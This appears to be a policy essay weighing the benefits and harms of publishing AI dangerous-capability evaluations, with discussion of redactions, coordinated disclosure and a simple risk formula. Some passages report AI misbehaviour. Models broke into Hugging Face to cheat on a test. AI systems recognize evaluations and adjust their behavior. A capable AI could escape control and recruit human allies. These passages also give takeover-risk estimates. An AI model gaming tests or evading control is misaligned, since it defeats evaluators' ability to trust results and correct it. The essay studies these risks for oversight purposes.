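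Hassett's remark does not show whether officials were reacting to the model or to the publicity around it, but their reaction to GPT-5.5 offers some evidence. OpenAI released that model to the public within weeks, and its results were similar in AISI's first comparison. If ability alone had alarmed officials, GPT-5.5 should have alarmed them at least as much, yet they kept naming Mythos. Anthropic's decision to withhold its model and its report of thousands of serious flaws probably mattered more than any score. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI came second and had put safeguards on its public model. Outside evaluation looks like the weakest of the possible causes because the government could test Mythos itself, though AISI's results may have made officials more confident.

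Publicity about a dangerous ability did not produce strict rules. The draft order that Trump declined to sign on May 21 would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. Some advisers and technology executives thought that was too long, and Trump said he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. The June 2 order cut the period to 30 days and made participation voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump adviser David Sacks secured both terms and, with an economic official, pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The order also gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide which models it should cover.

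People who wanted a longer review and people who wanted a shorter one could both cite Mythos. Anthropic had given each side an argument on April 7, when it wrote that governments had an essential role in assessing the risks and that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Later in June, the administration temporarily used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Test results don't explain this decision well. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* points out that the full GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, but OpenAI launched its model without similar trouble and expanded its partnerships abroad. Reports suggested that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed, and the company had already been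 in a dispute with the Pentagon for months. The controls may still have been partly about hacking, since a two-point gap on a saturated test proves little about which model was more dangerous. But if the government had restricted models according to their published scores, it would have had to restrict OpenAI's as well.

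## How the choice of what to publish changes the risks

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published success rates, search costs and an outline of its method, but withheld the details of almost every flaw the model had found. Evaluators can decide separately whether to publish each kind of information.

| Decision | What rivals gain | What the public gains | What regulators gain |
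|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that a test exists | A hint about which abilities evaluators take seriously | A reason to ask for the result | A result they can demand |
| Release the tasks | Material to train on or imitate | A way to judge how closely the test resembles real harm | A test they can run on other models |
| Describe the elicitation method | Techniques to try on their own models | A way to judge whether a low score is reassuring | A basis for minimum testing standards |
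| Give the exact score | The size of the gap between companies | The pace of progress | Notice that a model is nearing a threshold |
| State whether the model crossed a threshold | Confirmation that the ability is within reach | Knowledge that stronger precautions are due | A trigger for legal duties |
| Publish before release | A head start | Time to object | Time to intervene |

Announcing a test before running it gives rivals almost no useful information and makes a bad result harder to hide. Suppose a dangerous model goes through five independent tests, each with a 30% chance of missing the danger. There is an 83% chance that at least one test misses it, so a company that published only its most reassuring result could usually make the model look harmless. If the company had announced all five tests beforehand, readers would know to ask about the other four. Medical researchers register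 clinical trials in advance for the same reason.

Elicitation methods are riskier to publish. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. By that standard, Anthropic revealed little by describing the short prompt it had used with Mythos Preview, since anyone might have tried something similar. But outsiders need to know something about the method, because a low score means little if the evaluators barely tried to elicit the capability. An evaluator can report how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use without publishing the prompts. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as Cotra could.

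### Reporting a threshold instead of a score

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers follow different rules when reporting alignment and dangerous capability evaluations to each other. A developer that finds an important alignment problem would tell the others promptly, describing only in general terms how it trained the model. It would add details if a particular class of training methods seemed to be causing the problem. For dangerous capabilities, it would report only that a model had passed a threshold, and wait until deployment to share more. The rules differ because rivals can use news of an alignment problem to avoid the same mistake, whereas a capability score mainly shows them how far behind they are.

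The thresholds would be high so that developers reveal little about routine progress, but a breakthrough would be much harder to hide. Suppose the threshold is 90 on a 100-point scale, and rivals consider a company's model equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. There is a 90% chance that they hear nothing and learn only that the model is below 90. If the company does report crossing the threshold, they learn that its model is in the top ten points, which is nearly as informative as the score. If two companies both report crossing, each knows that the other is within ten points, and in race models close rivals cut the most corners.

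Reporting only whether a model has crossed a threshold also hides how close it is, which a regulator would want to know. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did this in effect, because it said "not yet" twofold without revealing how close the private estimate was. A third category for results too close to call would have given the public much more information and rivals hardly any.

Waiting until deployment to publish the details makes sense because rivals can then buy access and run their own tests. But a company may use a model internally for months, or never sell it to the public. The details of such a model could stay secret indefinitely, even though Shevlane and colleagues recognized that internal use can be dangerous enough to need evaluation beforehand. Counting the deadline from the first internal use would avoid this.

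Cotra writes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very difficult, both socially and legally, so companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. If so, developers would probably have to publish their threshold reports to inform each other, and investors would read them too.

### Telling defenders first

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and publishes the details after a patch is released or a deadline passes. Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities would apply this practice to AI abilities that can help both attackers and defenders. A developer or outside tester who found such an ability would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare for the danger, and the public would hear about the ability later.

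For example, if a developer found that an unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems, agencies could use the model to find weaknesses in power grids and water systems, and cloud providers could tighten security around the computers running it. If the dangerous ability were instead found in a freely downloadable tool for designing biological molecules, nobody could withdraw the tool, but a government could track how quickly such tools were improving and start work on countermeasures.

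An AI capability is harder to define than a software flaw, and harder to deal with because no single owner can patch it. Companies that fear liability might flood the coordinator with trivial reports, while companies unsure of their legal protection might report nothing.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed much the same logic without a government coordinator. Anthropic chose which organizations got the model early, and it stood to gain them as customers. The partners included Google, which develops competing models, so Anthropic could not help Google as a defender without also informing it as a competitor. A government coordinator would have no product to sell, but some of the defenders it helped could also be AI developers.

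### METR's choices for its chart

METR has tried to discourage companies from treating its time horizon chart as a contest. The METR researcher who answered Cole Wyeth listed several of its choices. METR does not color the models by company or publish a leaderboard. It keeps many tasks private, though largely to protect the test's accuracy. It also discussed risks in several sections of the original paper and has since added caveats and follow-up studies.

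These choices had few downsides for METR, but they have probably done little to reduce competition. Most people who follow AI know which company makes which model, so they don't need a color code to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. If the New York Times was right about the contest between those two companies, the chart's plain presentation did not prevent it.

The researcher also considered releasing numbers less often, making a worse benchmark and seeking less publicity. None seemed appealing at the time, though the researcher thought that could change. The researcher believes the public learns more from the chart than the companies do. If so, publishing less would mainly deprive the public of information.

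Publishing less often deserves more consideration than making the benchmark worse, which would defeat its purpose. If METR published all its new scores twice a year, no company could advertise a record in the week it launched a model, and the trend would still be visible. But at a doubling time of three and a half months, the best time horizon more than triples in six months, so the public would often see badly outdated numbers. METR could give governments the results privately in the meantime, but this would not help anyone else check a company's claims at launch.

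### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic generally holds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators extensive private access and lets them publish their conclusions with part of the evidence.

The limits of this arrangement became clear in November 2026, when Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about the speed-up of Anthropic's research, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

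Earlier redactions had mattered less. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it withheld details of OpenAI's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. In its early 2026 report on four companies, METR stated that redacted information had not been important to its conclusions except where it said so. One likely reason for the difference is that evaluators with deeper access rely more on evidence a company does not want to publish.

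The redactions left the most striking findings public. Besides the twofold estimate, Mowshowitz lists METR's conclusion that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz adds that these findings led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The redactions may have made Anthropic's methods harder to copy, but rivals and investors could still read the findings, so the redactions did little to reduce their value as advertising.

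They also made the conclusions harder to check. According to Brinsa, the twofold figure reflected the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Other researchers would need the evidence behind that judgment to tell whether it was reasonable.

### The cryptographic findings

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography and were adding safeguards so that the models would not help develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

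These are the strongest of the recent cases for withholding details, although they were research findings rather than evaluation scores. Replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, so publishing an attack could give criminals a long time to use it. The companies did reveal that weaknesses exist, which may encourage other researchers to look for them, but that hint is much less useful if nobody outside the companies knows which methods are weak.

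The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. On that view, secrecy gives defenders some time but not a lasting solution. Secrecy also means outsiders cannot verify that the public is in no immediate danger. Banks or software makers may put off replacing a weak method if they wrongly assume theirs is safe.

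### The halt to CAISI's public reports

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, 2026 that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The Journal's unnamed sources said the pause would last while the administration carried out its new executive order. Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government.

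In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 8, 2026), the Associated Press reported that the center, now renamed, had still not resumed publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and prominence. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

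Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had asked the administration on June 30 to let the center publish again where possible. In his letter, included in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he pointed out that the center had published serious security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that businesses could avoid them. A report on a model's vulnerabilities has much less potential to advertise a dangerous capability than a report on its skill at carrying out attacks, but the halt seems to have covered both.

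Budd also argued that publication strengthens the American AI industry by helping developers of models and benchmarks. Critics of capability evaluations worry about this same effect.

Even for dangerous capabilities, the halt probably kept little information from rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to publish system cards, and the UK's AI Security Institute published the Zero Energy results in December. The public mainly lost an independent check on the companies' claims.

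The administration also kept its testing rules secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not released the voluntary framework it finalized in August. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the official briefings might not volunteer for testing because they knew too little about the framework. Although keeping a test's answers secret protects the test, hiding its rules may mean that fewer models are tested.

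### Who should decide what stays secret

A developer can benefit from hiding bad news as well as from protecting real secrets, and outsiders often can't tell which it is doing. If companies redacted only bad news, readers would soon treat every redaction as an admission, but companies can also redact to protect trade secrets, so a redaction may be innocent. Suppose one report in five contains bad news, and companies redact heavily in 90% of those reports and in 60% of the others. A reader who sees heavy redactions should raise their estimate of the chance of bad news from 20% to only about 27%.

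Anthropic could have redacted its private estimate from the November review, but METR was able to publish it. Anthropic thus seems to have passed up a chance to hide bad news, which is some evidence of good faith. We can infer little from this about the evidence it did redact.

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but gain less than company employees from going faster, so they might balance safety and speed differently. Publishing evidence also helps outsiders distinguish a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. In May, for example, METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the small sample and the framing of a staff survey behind it. Readers can assess these criticisms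 without trusting METR. Stein-Perlman could fault companies for not explaining their results only because they had published the results.

Cotra's argument also explains why developers are cautious. If companies learn about each other mainly from public documents, a detailed report will spread ways of making models more capable along with ways of monitoring them. Cotra finds current reports too vague to help much with the practical problems of monitoring and alignment. Developers could publish more about their precautions without publishing more about how they make models more capable, although the two will sometimes be hard to separate.

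Developers know best which details would help a competitor, but they also have the most to gain from hiding bad results. Evaluators have less reason to hide them, but they may not recognize a trade secret, and they need the developer's cooperation. Governments have conflicts of interest too. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the results of classified tests with developers and researchers. The NSA can judge well what would help an attacker, but it also spies on foreign networks, so it can benefit from weaknesses that stay secret.

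A sensible compromise would let the developer propose redactions but require it to give a reason for each. The evaluator would keep the right to publish its overall conclusion, to describe what was redacted, and to say whether the redacted evidence makes the model look more or less dangerous. METR had roughly the first two of these in November. The third would sometimes be hard to use, since much of the evidence redacted then had several plausible interpretations. If the two sides disagreed, an independent body with access to the full report could decide.

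Redactions could also expire. A training technique that would help competitors today will be worth much less to them in a year or two, when they may have found it themselves. Researchers could still use the redacted evidence then to check whether METR's estimate was right.

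## When the harms would outweigh the benefits

Even if evaluators withhold a method or delay a score, publication will still do some harm, so somebody has to judge whether it does more good. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team asked him to explain publicly why he wanted it to share more of its findings, and in 2023 he guessed at the ratio of benefits to harms.

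### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI. He had in mind test tasks, results, descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements to agents that an evaluator couldn't easily leave out of a report. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk of an AI takeover by tens of percent. Companies that underestimate their models spend too little on security, and even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes a model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected evidence of dangerous abilities to have more effect on government policy than on investment.

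He had several reasons to expect little acceleration. The people pushing AI forward hardest were already running short of chips and trained researchers, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. They also knew the models well, so a published report mostly informed outsiders. Recent progress had come mainly from scale and depended little on a detailed understanding of what models could do. Developers also tend to find useful tricks by themselves, as when several people independently discovered step-by-step prompting within two months of GPT-3's release.

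Christiano also argued that faster progress now can mean slower progress later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, many cheap improvements would remain, and companies would find them quickly once they spent more. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer to find later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day.

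A day later would also be worth about twice as much as a day now, he thought, because researchers would be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. If *g* is the share of a day given back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, speeding up by one day changes the value of the time available for preparation by

$$gv-1$$

| Share of the day given back | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
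|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Under his central guesses, the gains and losses from acceleration are exactly equal. He expected the value of a day for policy work to double several more times, which would make acceleration a net gain. But he didn't rely much on this argument. He was reluctant to speed up agents deliberately, and in a footnote he judged that accelerating AI in general further was probably harmful on balance.

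The most useful objection in the comments was about what people would have done anyway. If hobbyists are about to build an agent, carefully testing it first in a controlled setting adds knowledge and very little danger. But building a better agent than anyone would otherwise have tried, or building it much sooner, may well be a bad idea. Evaluators can't always tell beforehand which they are doing. Christiano's ratio depends on the first case being much more common, and he had no data on that.

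Another commenter feared that companies would compete to do best on the team's tests, and suggested publishing only the best result any model achieved on each task. The team had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. This let readers see how far the technology had advanced without making it easy for any company to claim a win.

Christiano considered agents an unusually safe route to powerful AI because they worked in steps that people could read and judge. One commenter replied that developers would probably train agents end to end, rewarding them for completing long tasks by whatever means worked, and that the written steps would become a less faithful guide to what the agents were doing. This commenter still favored sharing capability information. Another noted that one could reject the argument about agents and accept the rest of Christiano's case.

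### What has changed since 2023

The commenter was closer to the truth about training. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. He thought recent incidents suggested that this could lead agents to undermine human control. In 2023, he had thought agents might become about as useful as people before they seriously gamed their rewards. That looks too optimistic now that models have broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

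His estimates of the danger have risen too. In the September statement he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In November he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). On a podcast soon afterwards, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are rough judgments, and the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But he clearly thinks the critical period may have begun.

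If so, days now are already valuable, and a later day is no longer worth twice as much as one now. That makes the trade in time look much worse. If *v* is 1 and each day of acceleration gives back half a day later, the result is a net loss of half a day.

The half day may also come back too late. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two researchers estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI until it surpasses every human expert, before 2029. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Suppose the half day comes back only from 2029 onward, is worth nothing if the explosion has already happened, and is otherwise worth twice as much as the same time now. Then a day of acceleration causes an expected net loss of about 0.2 days on Erdil's estimate and more than 0.5 on Kokotajlo's.

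Speeding up AI progress now could even speed up later progress, rather than being offset by a later slowdown. In 2023 Christiano rejected the idea that speeding up now would just build momentum. But his 2026 statement describes a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more and better automated researchers, who improve the algorithms again. If that loop is strong, a one-day speedup now could bring later advances forward by more than a day.

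Christiano still supports measurement and asks developers to share evidence about risk transparently. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is urgent to learn whether an AI able to overthrow a government is three, six or 12 months away. Evaluations also seem to have influenced him. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he cited a METR finding about Anthropic and the recent run of AI results in mathematics when he explained what had changed his view. He now sits on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so METR's work reached at least one person with a say in a developer's decisions.

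### A simple balance

A short critical period makes acceleration more costly, and it also makes a timely warning more valuable. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

$$\text{net benefit}=pR-A-L$$

Here *p* is the chance that publishing the results causes a protective decision that nobody would otherwise have made, and *R* is the risk that this decision removes. *A* is the risk added by acceleration and *L* the risk added by false assurance. *R*, *A* and *L* are percentage points of the risk of catastrophe. The net benefit is zero when

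$$p=\frac{A+L}{R}$$

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a protective decision would remove 2 points of risk, while acceleration adds 0.1 and false assurance adds 0.2. Publication then reduces risk overall only if it has more than a 15% chance of causing the decision. If acceleration and false assurance each add 0.5 points, the chance has to exceed 50%. Acceleration could add 0.1 points if, for example, publication brings powerful AI forward by a week and each lost week of preparation adds 0.1 points.

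Christiano's guess implies that *pR* is 5 to 10 times *A*. With *A* at 0.1 and *R* at 2, the chance of a protective decision would have to be 25 to 50%, which is high for one published result, though perhaps not for everything evaluators publish in a year. His ratio did not count the harm from false assurance separately. If the ratio is right, that harm would have to be four to nine times the harm from acceleration to cancel the benefit.

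Models may have become more likely to hide dangerous abilities during evaluations, which would then give false assurance. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in one of his Toronto lectures that AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

If *R*, *A* and *L* all double because the technology has become twice as dangerous, the break-even chance stays the same. The decision matters twice as much, but the added danger is not by itself a reason to decide either way.

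The terms also affect each other. A regulator who trusts a test enough to delay a model after a bad result will probably also relax after a good one, so a weak test that regulators trust has a high *p* and a high *L*. Better publicity for the test would raise both. Making the test more accurate would reduce *L* without making regulators less willing to act.

The formula can also compare publishing a result with keeping it private. Suppose a private test has a 20% chance of causing a protective decision, with no harm from acceleration and 0.1 points of harm from false assurance. With *R* at 2, its net benefit is 0.3. Suppose publishing raises the chance to 30% but adds 0.1 points of each harm. The net benefit is still 0.3, so publishing would be better only if it raised the chance above 30%.

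### Four situations

The table applies the balance to publication in four situations, with *R* at 2 points in each.

| Situation | *p* | *A* | *L* | Net benefit | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government is ready to act | 40% | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.6 | 10% |
| A close race, and nobody is able to act | 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 40% |
| Developers know privately what the public does not | 15% | 0.05 | 0.1 | +0.15 | 7.5% |
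| Imitators are a few months behind | 20% | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 25% |

**A government is ready to act.** Publication is easiest to justify in this case, provided the government is willing to act but still undecided. A participant in an online discussion of evaluations observed that alarming demonstrations are useful for convincing skeptical lawmakers. If lawmakers already agree, it is better not to tinker with anything dangerous. The formula's *p* is then close to zero, unless the government needs the result to decide which models a rule should cover.

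The benefit also depends on how strong the response is. After the publicity about Claude Mythos Preview, the US government settled on a voluntary review of up to 30 days. If a response that weak removed only half a point of risk, a 40% chance of causing it would just offset the harms in the first row.

A warning can also come too late to help a government that is willing to act. Gibbs reports Christiano's concern that a capable AI trying to escape control could recruit human allies and confuse people about what was happening. Ordinary people might not know whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing its power. This is a reason to publish early, while a government can still explain to the public why it is acting.

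Publishing evaluation results does the most harm when developers are in a close race and no authority can respond to the warning with rules. Rivals who learn that they are nearly level have a reason to cut corners. A developer may still benefit from testing its own model privately, because it may discover that the model needs stronger containment.

Whether anyone can act depends partly on how long a slowdown has to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as believing that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks the slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary. If Amodei is right, the US government can act alone, and the present may resemble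 the first row. But even a determined American president can't remove much of the risk alone if Lifland is right, so publishing would be worthwhile mainly if it made an agreement with China more likely.

An agreement would also reduce the harm from revealing information. Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, has proposed that the United States and China let each other see all their AI research, and then negotiate over which parts to ban. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, likes the idea but notes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. Under such a deal, each country could use details that would otherwise help a rival in a race to check that the other was keeping its promises. *A* would fall because neither country could freely use what it learned to race ahead.

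**Developers have private information about capabilities that the public lacks.** Christiano's argument is strongest in this case, because the people most able to speed up AI learn the least from publication. In another online exchange, someone asked whether opponents of publishing capability tests should also tell AI companies to stop talking about what their models can do. A critic answered that the concern was tests that make easy training targets, but conceded that the case is different if companies already have the information.

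Companies know their own results better than their rivals' results, so *A* is not zero. Outsiders may also learn more from the evidence than the companies did. For months while METR was preparing its early 2026 report on four companies, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss what the companies had provided. Cotra writes that many new considerations came up once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more people. METR also had to justify each question in advance by its link to misalignment risk, which left little room to discover unanticipated problems.

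Wider discussion can therefore reduce *L* by exposing mistakes, and it could also increase *R*. Cotra argues that the industry can't develop shared safety standards without much more concrete evidence about what companies do and how well it works. A standard that binds every developer would remove more risk than one company's decision to delay a model.

**When imitators are a few months behind**, the outcome depends on whether they or defenders use the time better. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability now and plans to release the model in three months. Imitators will have the same ability in six. If the developer says nothing until release, defenders get three months to prepare. If it publishes now and this speeds imitators up by one month, defenders get five. If it tells defenders privately and nothing leaks, they get six.

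Publishing is therefore better than staying silent in this example, unless it speeds up the imitators by more than three months or defenders ignore it. If defenders wait for the release anyway, publishing leaves them with only two months. The small negative number in the table is based on the assumption that many of them will wait, and a somewhat more optimistic guess would make it positive.

Imitators may also steal algorithms they can't develop themselves. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because the methods could be "quickly stolen". Christiano said that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to 12. He admitted that few people share his view. Even if the evaluator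 publishes nothing technical, thieves can use a published score to choose which company to target. *A* is therefore larger when the developer's security is poor.

### What "robustly positive" demands

Some people would support publishing dangerous capability evaluations only if it were robustly positive, meaning beneficial under every plausible set of assumptions. This is a much higher standard than being beneficial on average, because the lowest plausible value of *pR* has to exceed the highest plausible value of *A* + *L*. If *p* could be as low as 5%, *R* is 2, and *A* and *L* could each be as high as 0.5, the worst case is a loss of 0.9 points. Publishing would meet the standard only if the lowest plausible *p* were above 50%.

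Someone who acts on a best estimate would instead give each situation a probability and take the weighted average. If the four rows of the table are equally likely, publication has a net benefit of about −0.01 points. If the first row is twice as likely as each of the others, the net benefit is +0.11 points. Nobody knows how to set these probabilities, and a small change in them reverses the recommendation.

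The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes this predicament in *Cluelessness* (2016), which distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects. Greaves calls the first kind simple cluelessness. For example, helping a stranger across the road may change when other people meet and have children, and so who is alive centuries later. We have no reason to think these effects favor helping or not helping, so we can reasonably let them cancel out.

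Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. We have good reasons to expect one action's unpredictable effects to be better than another's, good reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Publishing a dangerous capability result is an example, because it gives rivals a reason to speed up and governments a reason to act, and we can't assume that the two effects are equal.

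One response is to stop insisting on a single probability and use a whole set of them. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen combines this idea with the maximality rule. Let 𝒫 be the set of probability estimates that a person considers reasonable, and let *U* be the value of an outcome. The rule excludes option *a* only if there is some other option *b* for which

$$E_P[U(b)]>E_P[U(a)]\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{P}$$

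If the estimates disagree about which option is better, the rule allows both. Mogensen applies it to a choice between donating to a charity that protects people from malaria and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Some reasonable estimates may favor the second charity once they include the long-run effects of saving lives. If so, the rule doesn't require anyone to choose the malaria charity, even though most people who compare charities by how much good they do think it is obviously better.

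In the table, publishing is better in the first and third rows, and withholding is better in the other two. The rule therefore lets a person who can't rule out any of the rows, or settle how likely each one is, do either. Refusing to rank the options is more honest than treating −0.01 as meaningful. But because the rule allows either choice, a company can publish or withhold according to its commercial interest and still claim to have acted reasonably.

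Christiano took the other side in 2023. He thought the decision whether to share should rest on best estimates of costs and benefits, because neither choice was safe by default and limiting public understanding could itself be catastrophic. He accepted that a small group shouldn't act alone against most people's estimates of the risk, but he believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing.

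He was right that neither choice is safe by default. The effect of withholding, compared with publishing, has the opposite sign in every row of the table. Withholding loses 0.6 points where a government was ready to act and gains 0.7 in the close race, so it isn't positive in every case either. Not testing at all has the same problem. It avoids accidents during tests and gives rivals nothing to read, but a developer may then release a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards because nobody knew what it could do.

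Someone could still prefer doing nothing on the grounds that evaluators are more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. That moral view needs its own defense. Uncertainty about the consequences doesn't support it, because the consequences of doing nothing are just as uncertain.

The maximality rule does exclude some choices. Suppose an evaluator is going to publish a score and is deciding whether to include prompts that took months to develop. If the score would persuade a government equally well without the prompts, and outsiders don't need them to judge the test, they only add to *A*. Leaving them out is then better in all four situations, so people who disagree about whether to publish the score can still agree to omit the prompts. They may not agree about the suggestion to publish only the best result on each task, because a regulator who wants to delay a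 model has to know which model it is.
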